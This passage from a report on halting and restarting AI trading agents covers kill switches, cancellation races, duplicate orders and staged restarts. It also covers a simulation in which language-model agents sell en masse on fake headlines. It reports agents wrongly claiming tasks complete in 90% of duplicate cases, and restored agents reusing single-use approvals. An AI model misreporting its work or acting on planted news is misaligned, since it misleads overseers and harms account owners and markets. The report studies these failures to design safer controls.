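| 15 seconds | $124,000 | $2,480 | $1,200 | $3,680 |
| 60 seconds | $484,000 | $9,680 | $300 | $9,980 |

The 15-second timer is the cheapest of the three here, but a 60-second timer costs less for a slower agent. If the gateway accepts only one $2,000 order a minute, the agent can submit at most two orders before the 60-second timer expires. The real fault then costs $80 a year and the total is $380, compared with $1,240 at 15 seconds. Most language-model agents are closer to this slower agent, so they can have a fairly long timer as long as the gateway enforces the slow rate.

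Blocking and cancelling can use different timers. A short block does little harm, because the agent's resting orders keep their place in the queue and the agent can continue when contact returns. The gateway could block new orders after 15 seconds and cancel the resting ones after 60. With the same log, the firm would have 40 false blocks a year but only 10 false cancellations. The resting orders would stay exposed for another 45 seconds, but their total value could no longer grow. A countdown at the venue, set somewhat longer than the gateway's, can cancel the orders if the gateway fails.

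## Stopping in the middle of an execution, and starting again

If a timer expires while an agent is halfway through a trade, the halt leaves the account with a position that nobody chose. None of the usual responses is always safe. Freezing leaves the position exposed to the market, cancelling open orders can remove a stop-loss or half of a hedge, and flattening costs money and may mean selling at a very bad price.

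Interrupting a plan does more harm in some cases than in others. When the owner of the $20,000 account stopped the agent after 140 of 400 shares, the account held a smaller version of the intended position. But if an agent is moving savings from one fund to another, a halt between the sale and the purchase leaves the owner in cash. An options agent that stops between two orders may have sold a put without buying the one that limits the loss. Whoever handles the halt needs to know which orders belong together, so the gateway should label each order with the plan it came from.

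### Cancellations that arrive too late

A cancellation is only a request, and the order can keep filling until the venue acts on it. FIX Trading Community's *Order State Changes*, part of a messaging standard that brokers and exchanges use worldwide, follows an order for 10,000 shares:

| Event | Shares filled | Shares still open |
|---|---|---|
| Trader sends the cancellation | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| A fill crosses it on the connection | 5,000 | 5,000 |
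| Broker reports "pending cancel" | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Another fill arrives | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Broker confirms the cancellation | 6,000 | 0 |

The trader tried to cancel 8,000 shares but stopped only 4,000. "Pending cancel" means only that the broker has received the request, so the order can still fill. In another of the standard's examples, the whole order fills first and the broker rejects the cancellation as too late. Cboe's *Cancel Reject Message Fields* lists the same reason for rejections on the company's US stock exchanges.

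A cancellation can also reach the venue before the order does, if the two travel over different connections. The venue then rejects the cancellation because it has no record of the order, and the order arrives afterwards and stays open. A stop procedure should therefore repeat the cancellation until the venue reports a final status for every order, such as filled, cancelled, rejected or expired. Venues can still cancel or correct individual trades after that, so the account needs another check at the end of the day.

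An agent that replaces an order risks ending up with both the old order and the new one. Binance's *General REST API Information* has an error code for cases where the exchange fails to cancel the old order but accepts the new one. An agent trying to reduce an order from 100 shares to 60 could then end up with orders for 160 in total.

### Orders that may or may not exist

When an order request gets no answer, Binance's *General Info* warns customers not to treat the timeout as a failed order, because the order may have gone through. Checking the order's status straight away may not settle the question. According to a reply in *FAQ*, a thread on Binance's developer forum about the error "Order does not exist", the status lookup reads from a database that a new order may not have reached yet.

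Sending the order again can be very expensive. On Facebook's first day of trading in 2012, Nasdaq failed to send confirmations for tens of thousands of trades. UBS wrote in a letter published by the SEC that its systems entered multiple orders before the confirmations arrived, leaving it with a large position it did not want. It lost 349 million Swiss francs, according to Fox Business' *UBS Halves 2Q Profit on Facebook IPO Exposure*. UBS blamed Nasdaq, but its own systems had kept sending orders without confirmation of which earlier ones had filled.

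Language models make the same mistake. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine of them on simulated services such as billing, e-mail and software deployment, and told them to carry out each action exactly once. When an action had gone through and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated it in just 0.5% of cases, because they checked first. When the request was still on its way, the same check found nothing, and they repeated the action in 56% of cases.

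Li also proves that checking cannot solve this by itself. Suppose one order has vanished and another is stuck in the network for longer than the agent will wait. Until the stuck order arrives, the agent cannot tell the two cases apart. To complete its task, it has to resend the vanished order, so it will also resend the stuck one, which then executes twice. Waiting longer helps only if somebody knows the maximum delay. With delays of between 40 seconds and two hours, a rule that waited an hour before checking avoided both duplicates and omissions in only 84% of runs.

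A halt avoids part of this problem, because nobody has to resend the agent's original orders. Orders that reduce risk are harder to handle, because they may need to be resent. If a program sells $400,000 of stock to close a position, gets no response and sells again, the account may end up with a $400,000 short position.

### Identifiers that make retries harmless

The standard remedy is to give each order a unique identifier and reuse it on every retry, which lets the sender try again without knowing what happened to the first attempt. Under the FIX standard, the sender can mark a message as a possible repeat. If the broker has already received an order with that identifier, it replies with the order's current status instead of creating another. Otherwise, it accepts the order as new.

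Li measured how much such identifiers help by running four models with two versions of the same services. In the first version, only a few of the services accepted identifiers. In the second, all of them accepted identifiers wherever a repeat could do harm.

| What happened to the first request | Duplicates, few identifiers | Duplicates, identifiers everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| It went through, but the reply was lost | 9% | 4% |
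| It went through 90 seconds late | 61% | 9% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% | 7% |

For delayed requests, none of the 432 retries that reused the original identifier caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the identifier off the first attempt or changed it on the retry. Ordinary software should therefore assign the identifier and store it before the order goes out. In 90% of cases with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so its report is no substitute for the venue's records.

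### A paired trade that stops halfway

Suppose an agent is set to buy $1 million of stock in company A and short $1 million of stock in a similar company, B, by selling borrowed shares. The trade is meant to profit if A does better than B, whether the market as a whole rises or falls. A halt interrupts the agent when it has bought $600,000 of A and shorted $200,000 of B. The account is then $400,000 net long, and its profit or loss depends mostly on the market.

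If both stocks have a daily volatility of 2% and move together, the typical change in one hour of a 6.5-hour trading day is:

$400,000 × 2% × √(1 / 6.5) ≈ $3,100

Trading costs 0.1% of the amount traded. The two ways to hedge are shorting more of B and selling some of A.

| Response | Cost now | Typical change in an hour | Later cost to exit | Later cost to finish the original trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
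| Freeze | $0 | $3,100 | $800 | $1,200 |
| Short $400,000 more of B | $400 | About $0 | $1,200 | $800 |
| Sell $400,000 of A | $400 | About $0 | $400 | $1,600 |
| Flatten both sides | $800 | $0 | $0 | $2,000 |

Freezing only postpones the cost of getting out. If the agent is faulty and the owner wants to get out, freezing, selling A and flattening all cost $800 in the end, while shorting more of B costs $1,600. If the halt was false and the agent later finishes its trade, shorting B adds no cost, because the agent was going to do that anyway, while selling A adds $800 and flattening adds $1,600. On cost alone, shorting B is therefore better than selling A when the halt is more likely false than correct.

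Selling A usually leaves less risk than shorting more of B, because two similar stocks never move exactly together. With a correlation of 0.8, the typical one-hour change in value is about $3,600 after a freeze, $3,000 after shorting more of B, and $1,000 after selling A. Shorting more of B balances the dollar amounts but leaves a large bet on the difference between the two companies, chosen by an agent that is now under suspicion. If the gateway checks each stock separately, selling A is also the only one of the two trades that works in reduce-only mode, because shorting more of B enlarges a position.

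In a thin market, where few people are trading, the ranking can reverse. If trading costs rise to 2%, hedging costs $8,000 and flattening costs $16,000. If costs are likely to return to normal within an hour, freezing and hedging later saves $7,600 but exposes the owner to a typical gain or loss of $3,100. For an owner who will accept a typical gain or loss of $1 to save $1, waiting becomes worthwhile once trading costs exceed about 0.9%.

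But thin markets are often volatile too. At 6% daily volatility, the typical one-hour change is $9,400, and hedging at least part of the position makes sense again. Selling A in equal slices over the hour is a compromise. It usually gets better prices than one large order and reduces the typical change to about 58% of its size under a freeze. An owner who cannot absorb a large loss should pay to reduce the position even if waiting looks cheaper on average.

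### When the agent is a market maker

Halting a market maker also affects other traders. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) describes algorithmic firms as a major source of liquidity in many of the busiest markets. Suppose one of them offers to buy a share at $39.99 and sell it at $40.01, and the next-best prices are $39.90 and $40.10. If it withdraws, a trader who sells 10,000 shares receives about $900 less. The damage is greater when many firms withdraw at once.

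A partial withdrawal can be better for everyone than a full one. A market maker that holds 5,000 shares could cancel its offer to buy and keep its offer to sell, which shrinks its position and leaves other traders a price to buy at. This works only if its prices are reliable. If its price feed has frozen, it should immediately withdraw both offers, before faster traders exploit its outdated prices.

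The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which sets the pre-trade checks described earlier, requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm "without creating disorderly trading conditions". It also requires them to have another way to manage the orders and positions the algorithm leaves behind.

### The stop procedure

The steps below apply whether a person or an automatic rule triggered the halt.

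1. Block new orders at the gateway, including child orders from execution programs. Keep a route open for the person or program that will reduce the risk.
2. Cancel unexecuted orders, except protective orders that the rules exempt.
3. Confirm the final status of every order with the venue. FIA recommends that exchanges provide a way to view and cancel orders that does not depend on the trading connection, which may be the thing that has failed.
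4. Reconcile the fills by comparing the firm's own records with those of the venue and broker. The European regulation requires firms to do this in real time if they receive the outside records in real time.
5. Assess the exposure of the whole account, including the worst case for any order whose status is still unknown.
6. Choose reduce-only mode, a hedge or flattening, under rules fixed beforehand.

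A hedge placed before the third step can turn out to be too large. Suppose the paired trade still has a $100,000 order to short B resting at the venue. If a program sells $400,000 of A before the cancellation is final and the resting order then fills, the account ends up $100,000 net short. Waiting a minute for confirmation exposes the account to a typical change in value of about $400, which is tolerable.

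If the venue does not respond in time, the program can hedge the part that is certain. The account is either $300,000 or $400,000 net long, so selling $300,000 of A leaves at most $100,000 unhedged and cannot make the position short.

Fixed rules for the last step save time and prevent somebody who has just seen a large loss from improvising. A simple set might look like this, with thresholds that each firm adjusts to its own markets:

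| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| The position makes sense by itself, and nobody has confirmed a fault | Reduce-only mode |
| Linked orders are incomplete, and trading costs less than 0.5% | Hedge by shrinking the larger side |
| A person has confirmed a fault, and trading costs less than 0.5% | Flatten |
| Trading costs more, or there is no reliable price | Freeze, keep protective orders and call a person |
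| The loss could exceed what the owner can afford | Reduce the position in slices, even at a high cost |

### The agent's unfinished plan

A halt can also leave unfinished work inside the agent. The agent may have chosen orders that it has not sent, made tool calls that have not returned, or obtained approvals that it has not used. The supervisor should ask the venue about the unreturned calls. It should discard the unsent orders and void the unused approvals, because prices may have moved.

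Simply restoring the agent from a saved checkpoint is dangerous, because restoring its memory does not undo its trades. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a simulated bank that rejected any transfer whose reference number it had already seen. The agent sent a payment, crashed, and restarted from a checkpoint saved before the payment. It then sent the payment again with a new reference number, and the bank accepted it. The payment was duplicated in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. The test used only one model, but the problem is general, because an identifier prevents duplicates only if it is still available after the agent's memory is reset. A restored trading agent could therefore buy the same 400 shares twice.

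Restoring an agent can also bring back approvals it has already used. In two further trials, a restored agent reused a single-use approval at a service that checked only whether the approval was genuine. A service that kept its own list of used approvals rejected the reused ones.

Software for running agents does not reliably prevent such repeats. Zheng and colleagues surveyed 12 frameworks and found none that guarantees a tool call takes effect exactly once. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) tested one of them, LangGraph, with a tool call that needed approval. The call ran once after the approval, as intended. When the tester resumed the agent again with an edited decision, LangGraph ignored the edit and ran the call a second time with the old value. A customer who approved an order and then tried to correct it could therefore have the original order placed twice.

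*AgentRewind* (2026) offers a partial solution. It restores an agent by reading earlier model replies and tool results from a log, so nothing before the checkpoint runs again. But everything after the checkpoint runs live, so an agent restored to a point before its purchase can still repeat the purchase.

Zheng and colleagues propose recording every irreversible action and having a language model compare the restored agent's new requests with that record. They have not tested this. In trading, ordinary code can do most of the comparison, because every order states its stock, direction and quantity. The gateway could hold any order that closely resembles one from just before the halt and ask a person whether it is a repeat.

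Starting a new session is usually simpler than resuming the old plan. The agent can begin with its current positions from the broker, the approved strategy and a short explanation of the halt. It loses some of its earlier analysis, but much of that will be out of date.

### Who restarts the agent, and with what memory

A firm has to decide in advance who can approve restarting an agent, normally whoever imposed the halt and a risk officer, as described earlier. Each needs a deputy, since a halt may happen at night. Before agreeing, they should know what caused the halt, what has changed since, and whether the agent's records match the broker's. If nobody can explain the halt, restarting the agent means assuming it was a false alarm.

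Investigators need a complete copy of the agent's memory from the time of the halt, but the agent needs a clean memory before it restarts. Deleting a fake headline from the old memory may not be enough, because the agent may also have stored conclusions based on it, such as a note that the company is a fraud. Rebuilding the memory from trusted records is safer than trying to find everything in the old one that might be contaminated.

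The version of the European regulation in the FCA's handbook requires firms to have set methods for testing an algorithm before a "substantial update". Repairing an agent by replacing its model or rewriting its prompt should count as a substantial update, because the repaired agent is in some ways a new one.

### A staged return

The FCA reviewed ten firms that trade with their own money and found that they introduced new algorithms slowly, starting with small pilot trades that staff examined closely. The same approach suits an agent that is returning from a halt:

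| Stage | Largest new order | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Watch only | None; the gateway records what the agent proposes | A person has reviewed a day of proposals |
| Pilot | 5% of normal | 20 orders have filled and match the broker's records |
| Partial | 25% of normal | Five trading days have passed without an alarm |
| Normal | 100% | None |

The pilot stage limits losses better than it finds faults. A fault that affects one order in ten has a 12% chance of staying hidden through 20 orders, and one that affects one order in a hundred has an 82% chance. Orders that close positions taken before the halt should be exempt from the small limit on order size, because otherwise the agent might need weeks to close them.

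### Automatic or manual resumption

An agent that stops and restarts at the same threshold can switch on and off repeatedly. Suppose it halts when the gap between buying and selling prices exceeds 0.5% and resumes when the gap falls below 0.5%. If successive readings are 0.48%, 0.52%, 0.49% and 0.51%, the agent halts twice in four readings, each time cancelling its orders and losing their place in the queue. Setting a lower threshold for restarting prevents this. For example, the agent could halt above 0.5% and resume only after the gap has stayed below 0.3% for 15 minutes.

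Separate thresholds for halting and restarting do not work well for losses. After a freeze, a rise in the market can lift the account above the restart level before anyone has fixed anything. After the owner flattens the account, its value no longer changes, so it never reaches that level. A person should therefore decide when to end a loss halt.

For other halts, automatic resumption is cheaper on average if:

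chance that the fault remains × loss if it does < cost of waiting for a person

If a person takes two hours to respond, each hour of missed trading costs $20, and resuming with the fault still present would lose $3,000, then restarting without waiting for the person makes sense only if the chance that the fault is still present is below about 1.3%. A brief network failure could meet that standard once the connection is stable and the agent's records match the broker's. Even if only one in 11 drift alarms is correct, the chance of a real fault is about 9%, which is too high for an automatic restart.

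Automatic restarts also need a limit, such as two a day. A third halt suggests that the cause remains, even if the readings look normal between halts.

### Testing a halt before anyone needs it

European rules require firms to run yearly tests of their arrangements for handling disruptions, including how they shut down an algorithm. These tests should start on a simulated exchange that can, on demand, lose a reply, delay an order, deliver an order twice, fill an order while a cancellation is pending and then cut off the price feed. The FCA found that some firms test their algorithms on real periods of market stress, while others use simulations that are less sophisticated or cover too few scenarios.

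A simulation cannot show whether the broker's connection, passwords and permissions will work when they are needed, so a firm also needs a small live test. It can place an order for one share at a price far from the market, trigger the halt and measure how long the venue takes to confirm the cancellation. The agent should keep trying to trade during the test, because a switch that works when the agent is idle may miss orders when it is busy. The firm should also test the restart, and run the test at least once when the usual operator is away.

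If 20 independent tests all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 tests, all successful. An annual exercise mainly shows whether people know the procedure, while frequent automated tests are more likely to find rare technical failures.

### Do 72% of US banks lack a kill switch?

Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance services, surveyed 230 US banking professionals in April for its *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026). It asked, "In which area of AI incident response is your institution least prepared?" Regulatory reporting of AI failures received 37.83% of the answers and kill-switch protocols 34.35%, about 72% together. The other two choices were compensating customers and preparing for attacks.

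Respondents compared four areas within their own bank. Someone could choose kill switches even if their bank has a good one, because it is even better at the other three, while someone whose bank has no kill switch might choose reporting because it is in a worse state. The survey therefore doesn't show how many banks lack kill switches or reporting. It also covers AI in banking generally, such as lending and fraud detection, and includes little about trading.

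The claim seems to have grown stronger as people repeated it. A press release from Wolters Kluwer (2026) described the 34.35% as meaning that kill-switch protocols "aren't in place". The trade newspaper American Banker then put the combined figure in a headline, *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, although the article gives the actual question. Wang and Saxena repeat the claim that 72% of US banks lack these protocols. Corporate Compliance Insights reports the result correctly, as the two areas in which respondents felt least prepared.

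Untested controls may be a more common problem than missing ones. *Banks are scaling AI. They aren't governing it fast enough* (2026), a survey of 950 executives by the consultancy Grant Thornton, found that banks were more likely than any other industry to say their AI controls were untested. Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former Bank of America technology executive, told American Banker that a kill switch isn't a control if you haven't tested it in production.

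## Sudden market shocks and many agents halting at once

A firm can test how its own agents stop, but not what happens when hundreds of agents elsewhere stop or sell in the same minute. A stop-loss limits one owner's loss by adding a sell order to a falling market. If many agents have stop-losses at similar levels, each sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next one. Halting can also do harm, because an agent that stops trading may have been one of the few buyers.

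A price-shock halt stops an agent when the market price moves too far too fast, regardless of the state of the agent's own account. An exchange's circuit breaker has a similar trigger but stops everyone from trading, whereas the agent's owner can still trade by hand after a price-shock halt.

### The Flash Crash of May 6, 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share prices fell about 9% and recovered within the hour. The US regulators' final report traced the start of the fall to one large automated order to sell stock index futures on a day when investors were already nervous.

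Many trading firms then protected themselves. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, some widened the gap between their buying and selling prices, some withdrew part of their orders and some stopped bidding altogether. Others went back to manual trading but could handle only a few securities. Prices were falling in many markets at once, and firms feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. It was reasonable for each firm to stop, but their combined withdrawal left too few buyers.

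WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that about 8,000 shares fell 5% to 15%. Where market makers had left, some orders traded at stub quotes, placeholder prices so far from the market that nobody expects to trade at them. Regulators' preliminary findings, covered in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, also suggested that automated stop-loss orders may have worsened the fall.

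An automatic five-second pause at CME seems to have helped. Futures prices stopped falling after it, according to the final report, although many individual shares kept falling.

### How US exchanges pause a single stock

After the Flash Crash, US exchanges introduced Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD), which pauses trading in one stock at a time. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) describes the steps:

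1. The system averages the stock's trades over the past five minutes to get a reference price. It updates this price only if the new average is at least 1% away.
2. It sets a band around the reference price. For stocks above $3, the band is 5% either way for large companies and 10% for most others.
3. No exchange may execute a trade outside the band. If the lowest selling price on offer drops to the bottom of the band, or the highest buying price rises to the top, a 15-second countdown starts.
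4. If the orders at the edge of the band have not traded or gone away after 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes.

A large-company stock with a reference price of $25 can therefore trade between $23.75 and $26.25. In 2025 the countdown started 97,195 times, but only 11% of those cases led to a pause, for a total of 10,763 pauses, or about 43 a day. Most were in smaller companies, while the roughly 1,000 large-company stocks together averaged less than one a day.

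LULD does not cover options. If a stock pauses while an agent is hedging with options on that stock, the agent may be able to trade only one side of the position. The same can happen in the paired trade described earlier if company A's stock pauses and company B's does not. The gateway should then block orders that would enlarge the imbalance.

The five-minute bands apply only from 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m. According to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026), several US exchanges were due to start overnight trading, from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., on December 6, 2026. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets out fixed overnight bands, which the SEC approved in August. The lower band is 20% below the official close or the last sale as of 7:45 p.m., whichever is lower, and the upper band is 20% above whichever is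 higher. A stock that closed at $40 and last traded at $41 could move between $32 and $49.20 during the night. Neither set of bands applies from 4:00 to 9:30 a.m., when many companies publish earnings.

An agent that trades outside normal hours gets less protection from the exchange when it may need that protection most. Overnight trading made up only 0.8% of US volume in the second quarter of 2026, and analysts expect larger short-term price moves overnight than during the day.

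### How three models reacted to false news

The best evidence on how AI agents might behave in a sudden market fall comes from Wang and Saxena's stock-trading paper, whose framework is called FARSIGHT. They first measured how language models trade a single position, then simulated hundreds of agents trading the same way in one market.

The models were GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each received 108 market snapshots three times and had to answer each one with buy, sell or hold. A snapshot gave recent prices and a position of 300 shares, which the agent either had just bought or was holding at a 3% loss. Half the snapshots also contained an unsourced headline about a US regulatory investigation into the company's accounts.

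Wang and Saxena then replayed four real hoaxes. Two were the Emulex press release and the 2013 tweet from a hijacked news account, both described earlier. The others were a fake 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon and a 2022 tweet from a fake Eli Lilly account.

| False news | Luna sold | DeepSeek sold | Gemini sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented headline about an investigation | 77% | 100% | 100% |
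| Emulex press release | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tweet from the hijacked news account | Almost never | 99% | 96% |
| Pentagon explosion | Almost never | 99% | 90% |
| Eli Lilly tweet | 0% | 25% | 97% |

When the models sold on the invented headline, they sold all or nearly all of the 300 shares. Luna was much more careful with the tweet and the Pentagon report. It held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions about them, and in 307 it answered that the news needed confirmation.

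Gemini's result for the hijacked-account tweet depended on whether the tweet named Barack Obama. The original did, but Wang and Saxena replaced his name with "the President". With the name left in, Gemini sold in only 28% of cases, and most of its other answers mentioned the 2013 hack or called the tweet a hoax. It had apparently memorised the event. Testing an agent on famous hoaxes may therefore make it look safer than it would be against a new hoax.

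The models differed more when there was no headline. Luna never traded on price changes alone. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price fell 6% and its position was already losing money. Gemini often bought more after a fall if it had just bought the shares, but sometimes sold if it was at a loss.

### A market with hundreds of agents

In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, one stock worth $100 trades for an hour. Value traders buy when the price is below $100 and sell when it is above. The agents each hold 300 shares and decide at staggered times, once every 240 seconds, which is the decision time measured for TradingAgents. Each agent buys or sells with the probabilities measured for its model, and it sells all its shares in one order.

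Ten minutes into the hour, one of three shocks begins:

- A fake headline reaches about 93% of the agents. Without any agents, the price falls by 0.1%.
- A seller unrelated to the agents sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes, which lowers the price by 2.6%.
- A larger seller sells 220,000 shares over five minutes and causes a 9.2% crash, similar in size to that of 2010.

The two sellers' effects follow almost directly from how fast the value traders buy. For each dollar the price is below $100, they buy 80 shares a second, so the fall levels off at about:

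fall in dollars = shares sold per second / 80

The smaller seller sells 200 shares a second, which gives a fall of $2.50. The larger one sells 733 a second, which gives $9.17.

Together, 400 agents also hold 120,000 shares, but after a fake headline they try to sell almost all of them within four minutes. The formula gives a fall of nearly 6%, while the simulation produced 9.6%, probably because orders of 300 shares arrive unevenly in a market that gets thinner as it becomes more volatile.

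Wang and Saxena ran each setting 50 times, using the same random events across settings so they could compare them. They counted a fall of at least 5% as a flash crash. After the headline, DeepSeek agents caused a flash crash in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 92% with 200 and all runs with 300. With 400 agents, their owners lost 5.2% compared with holding the shares. An attacker who had sold the stock short before posting the headline would have profited without hacking any agents.

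DeepSeek agents also made the other two shocks worse, because they sold as the price fell. Gemini agents did too, but less so. Luna agents had no effect on either shock.

### What each control did

Wang and Saxena tested three controls, none of which needs the trading model's cooperation:

- *Price-shock freeze.* If the price falls within 60 seconds by more than three times the standard deviation of 60-second moves in a calm market, the system blocks the agents' new orders for ten minutes, including orders still in flight.
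- *Loss limit.* An agent must stop trading once it has lost 3% of the value of a full position, as measured by the broker's prices. This control also caps each agent's position at 300 shares.
- *Second source.* An agent may act on a headline only if another source confirms it. Nobody confirms the fake one.

The table shows the average deepest fall in price with 400 DeepSeek agents. The last row uses a simulated version of LULD without the other controls.

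| Controls | Fake headline | Smaller seller | Larger seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Price-shock freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Loss limit | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Second source | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Freeze and loss limit | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Exchange pause only | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |

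The freeze was the only control that worked well on its own against all three shocks. The loss limit reacted more slowly to the headline because the agents sold before any of them had lost 3%, and 6% of those runs still ended in a flash crash. A second source prevented every crash from the headline but could not help when the agents were reacting to prices.

A second source may also be wrong, for example if one news outlet copied another. When the check failed for half of the 400 agents, the market crashed in 88% of runs. Adding the freeze and the loss limit prevented all of these crashes.

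The exchange pause never started in the 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents. Its reference price is a five-minute average that follows the market down, so a steady fall can stay inside the band. If a stock drops evenly from $100 to $92 over four minutes, the average ends at $96.80 and the bottom of a 5% band is $91.96, just below the market price. The larger seller triggered the pause about twice per run, but the agents still deepened that crash from 9.2% to 12.9%.

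Real exchanges might be slightly more likely to pause trading, because their reference price changes only in steps of at least 1% and so lags the market a little more. But the simulated market resembles a thinly traded stock, and many such stocks have a 10% band, which would make a pause even less likely.

### Halting instead of selling

The most useful result for someone designing a halt came when Wang and Saxena replaced the loss limit with a stop-loss. Both triggered at a 3% loss, but the limit stopped an agent from trading, while the stop-loss sold the agent's shares. With stop-losses, 400 of 450 shocks ended with the stock losing more than half its value.

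When an agent sells 300 shares in a calm market, the simulated price falls by 12 cents. If 25 agents do this in the same second, the price falls by $3, enough to trigger the stop-loss of every agent that bought at $100. If all 400 agents then sell before anyone can buy, the price falls by $48 in total. In a volatile market, each sale can move the price up to five times as much.

The freeze did not help, because the stop-losses were set up to bypass it. With both the freeze and the stop-losses in place, the larger seller caused a collapse in all 150 runs. The 50 shocks that did not end in a collapse were probably those in which Luna agents faced the smaller seller, because Luna does not sell on price changes and a 2.6% fall is too small to trigger a 3% stop-loss.

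A collapse of more than half is probably an exaggeration, because real owners buy at different prices and set different stop-losses, and many investors would want a sound company's shares at half price. But the direction of the result fits regulators' concern about stop-loss orders in 2010.

It also conflicts with what is best for a single account. Barton and colleagues found in a recalculation that automatic exits improved the average result, but they assumed that the exits would not move market prices. That is reasonable for one small account but not for hundreds selling together. The positions were also leveraged, so waiting could lead to liquidation.

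An owner who holds shares without borrowing can usually tolerate a freeze. One who has borrowed may have to sell, but can do so gradually, starting at a level chosen for that account rather than at a round number such as 5%. A broker with thousands of agents should be especially careful about giving them all the same default stop-loss.

In a separate test, Wang and Saxena examined whether a halt traps owners in a stock whose real value has fallen. The bad news was true and lowered that value by 8%. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value, and their owners ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind people who held. With the freeze and loss limit, the price settled within 0.1% of the new value. Most of the avoidable loss in this test came from selling too cheaply. The test covered only an hour, though, and an agent that stays frozen while a company slowly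 fails could do much worse.

### The cost in calm markets

The freeze sometimes fired when nothing was wrong, because the agents' own trades could move the price enough to trigger it.

| 400 agents in a calm hour | False halts, threshold of 3 standard deviations | False halts, threshold of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Gemini | 2.4 | 1.5 |

At the lower threshold, Gemini agents would be frozen for up to 24 minutes of every hour. With both the freeze and the loss limit, their trading fell from 9.8% of their holdings per hour to 4.1%. Part of this drop came from the 300-share cap, which stopped them from buying because they already held 300 shares. A cap of 600 let them buy and hardly changed how far prices fell under the loss limit.

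The trigger is very sensitive. Judging by the market's random noise, a three-standard-deviation fall is only about 0.2%. For a real stock with 2% daily volatility, it would be about 0.3% in a minute. If one-minute moves were normally distributed, a fall that large would occur about once every two trading days. In practice it would happen more often, because extreme moves are more common than in a normal distribution and prices move more during the busy market open.

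A slow agent loses little during a ten-minute freeze that ends by itself, so its owner can accept many more false freezes than false drift alarms, which halt the agent until a person responds. A market maker would lose much more from each false freeze. With the threshold at five standard deviations, the freeze and loss limit still kept the fall in each shock within 1.5 percentage points of the fall without agents, so this higher threshold looks like the better starting point.

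Faster models would not remove the need for the freeze. When DeepSeek agents made decisions every 60 seconds instead of every 240, they deepened the larger seller's crash to 35.9% because they sold sooner as the price fell.

### How realistic the simulation is

The simulated accounts are much larger than typical retail accounts. Each holds $30,000 of one stock, while Robinhood's agentic accounts averaged less than $1,700. Matching the 400 simulated agents would take about 7,000 average agentic accounts, all fully invested in the same stock.

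Wang and Saxena note that in a market five times deeper, 1,500 agents would crash the price, only about 1% of Robinhood's agentic accounts. But those agents would hold $45 million, or about 18% of the money in all of those accounts, so today's retail agents are unlikely to crash a large stock by accident. A small stock is more vulnerable, especially overnight.

The assumption that all agents have the same 240-second cycle also matters. The table shows how often the fake headline caused a flash crash when Wang and Saxena changed one assumption at a time.

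| Change | 200 DeepSeek agents | 400 DeepSeek agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 100% |
| Twice as much buying by value traders | 0% | 100% |
| Market does not get thinner in a crash | 0% | 100% |
| Headline reaches only half of the agents | 0% | 100% |
| Each agent splits its sale into four orders | 0% | 100% |
| Agents have five different investing styles | 4% | 100% |
| Each agent has its own cycle of 60 to 600 seconds | 0% | 13% |

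Running agents on different cycles worked best because it spread their sales over time. This raised the number of agents needed for a crash, but 600 agents still crashed the market in 97% of runs. Real agents run on different schedules, but a popular product that checks the news at fixed times could make many of them act at the same time.

Assigning different investing styles had a drawback, because Luna agents told to act as momentum traders sold on price changes alone, which Luna agents had never done. In every run with a mix of styles, 400 Luna agents turned the 2.6% fall caused by the smaller seller into a flash crash.

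One check replaced the measured probabilities with live answers from Luna. During the ten minutes after the headline, Luna made a separate decision for each agent, based on prices that its earlier sales had already moved. The market crashed in 9 of 10 runs with 200 agents, the same as before, so fixed probabilities do not seem to explain the crashes.

### Rushing to sell before a pause

Critics of circuit breakers argue that traders who expect a pause will sell early to avoid being locked in. The price then falls faster as it approaches the trigger, which economists call the magnet effect.

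The best-known example is from China in January 2016, when a new rule paused the stock market for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index of large companies fell 5%, and closed it for the day if the index fell 7%. Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016) describes how, on January 4, the index's loss reached 7% within seven minutes of the first pause ending. On January 7, the market was open for only 29 minutes in total. Regulators then suspended the rule.

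In Fortune's *China's trading day only lasted 29 minutes* (2016), the finance professor Liu Jing blamed the falling yuan and tension over North Korea as well as the circuit breaker. The CFA Institute's *China's Circuit Breaker* (2016) reported that, before the suspension, regulators said the system protected investors but needed fine-tuning and time for people to adapt. The two triggers were too close together. After the first pause, another fall of about two percentage points was enough to stop trading for the day.

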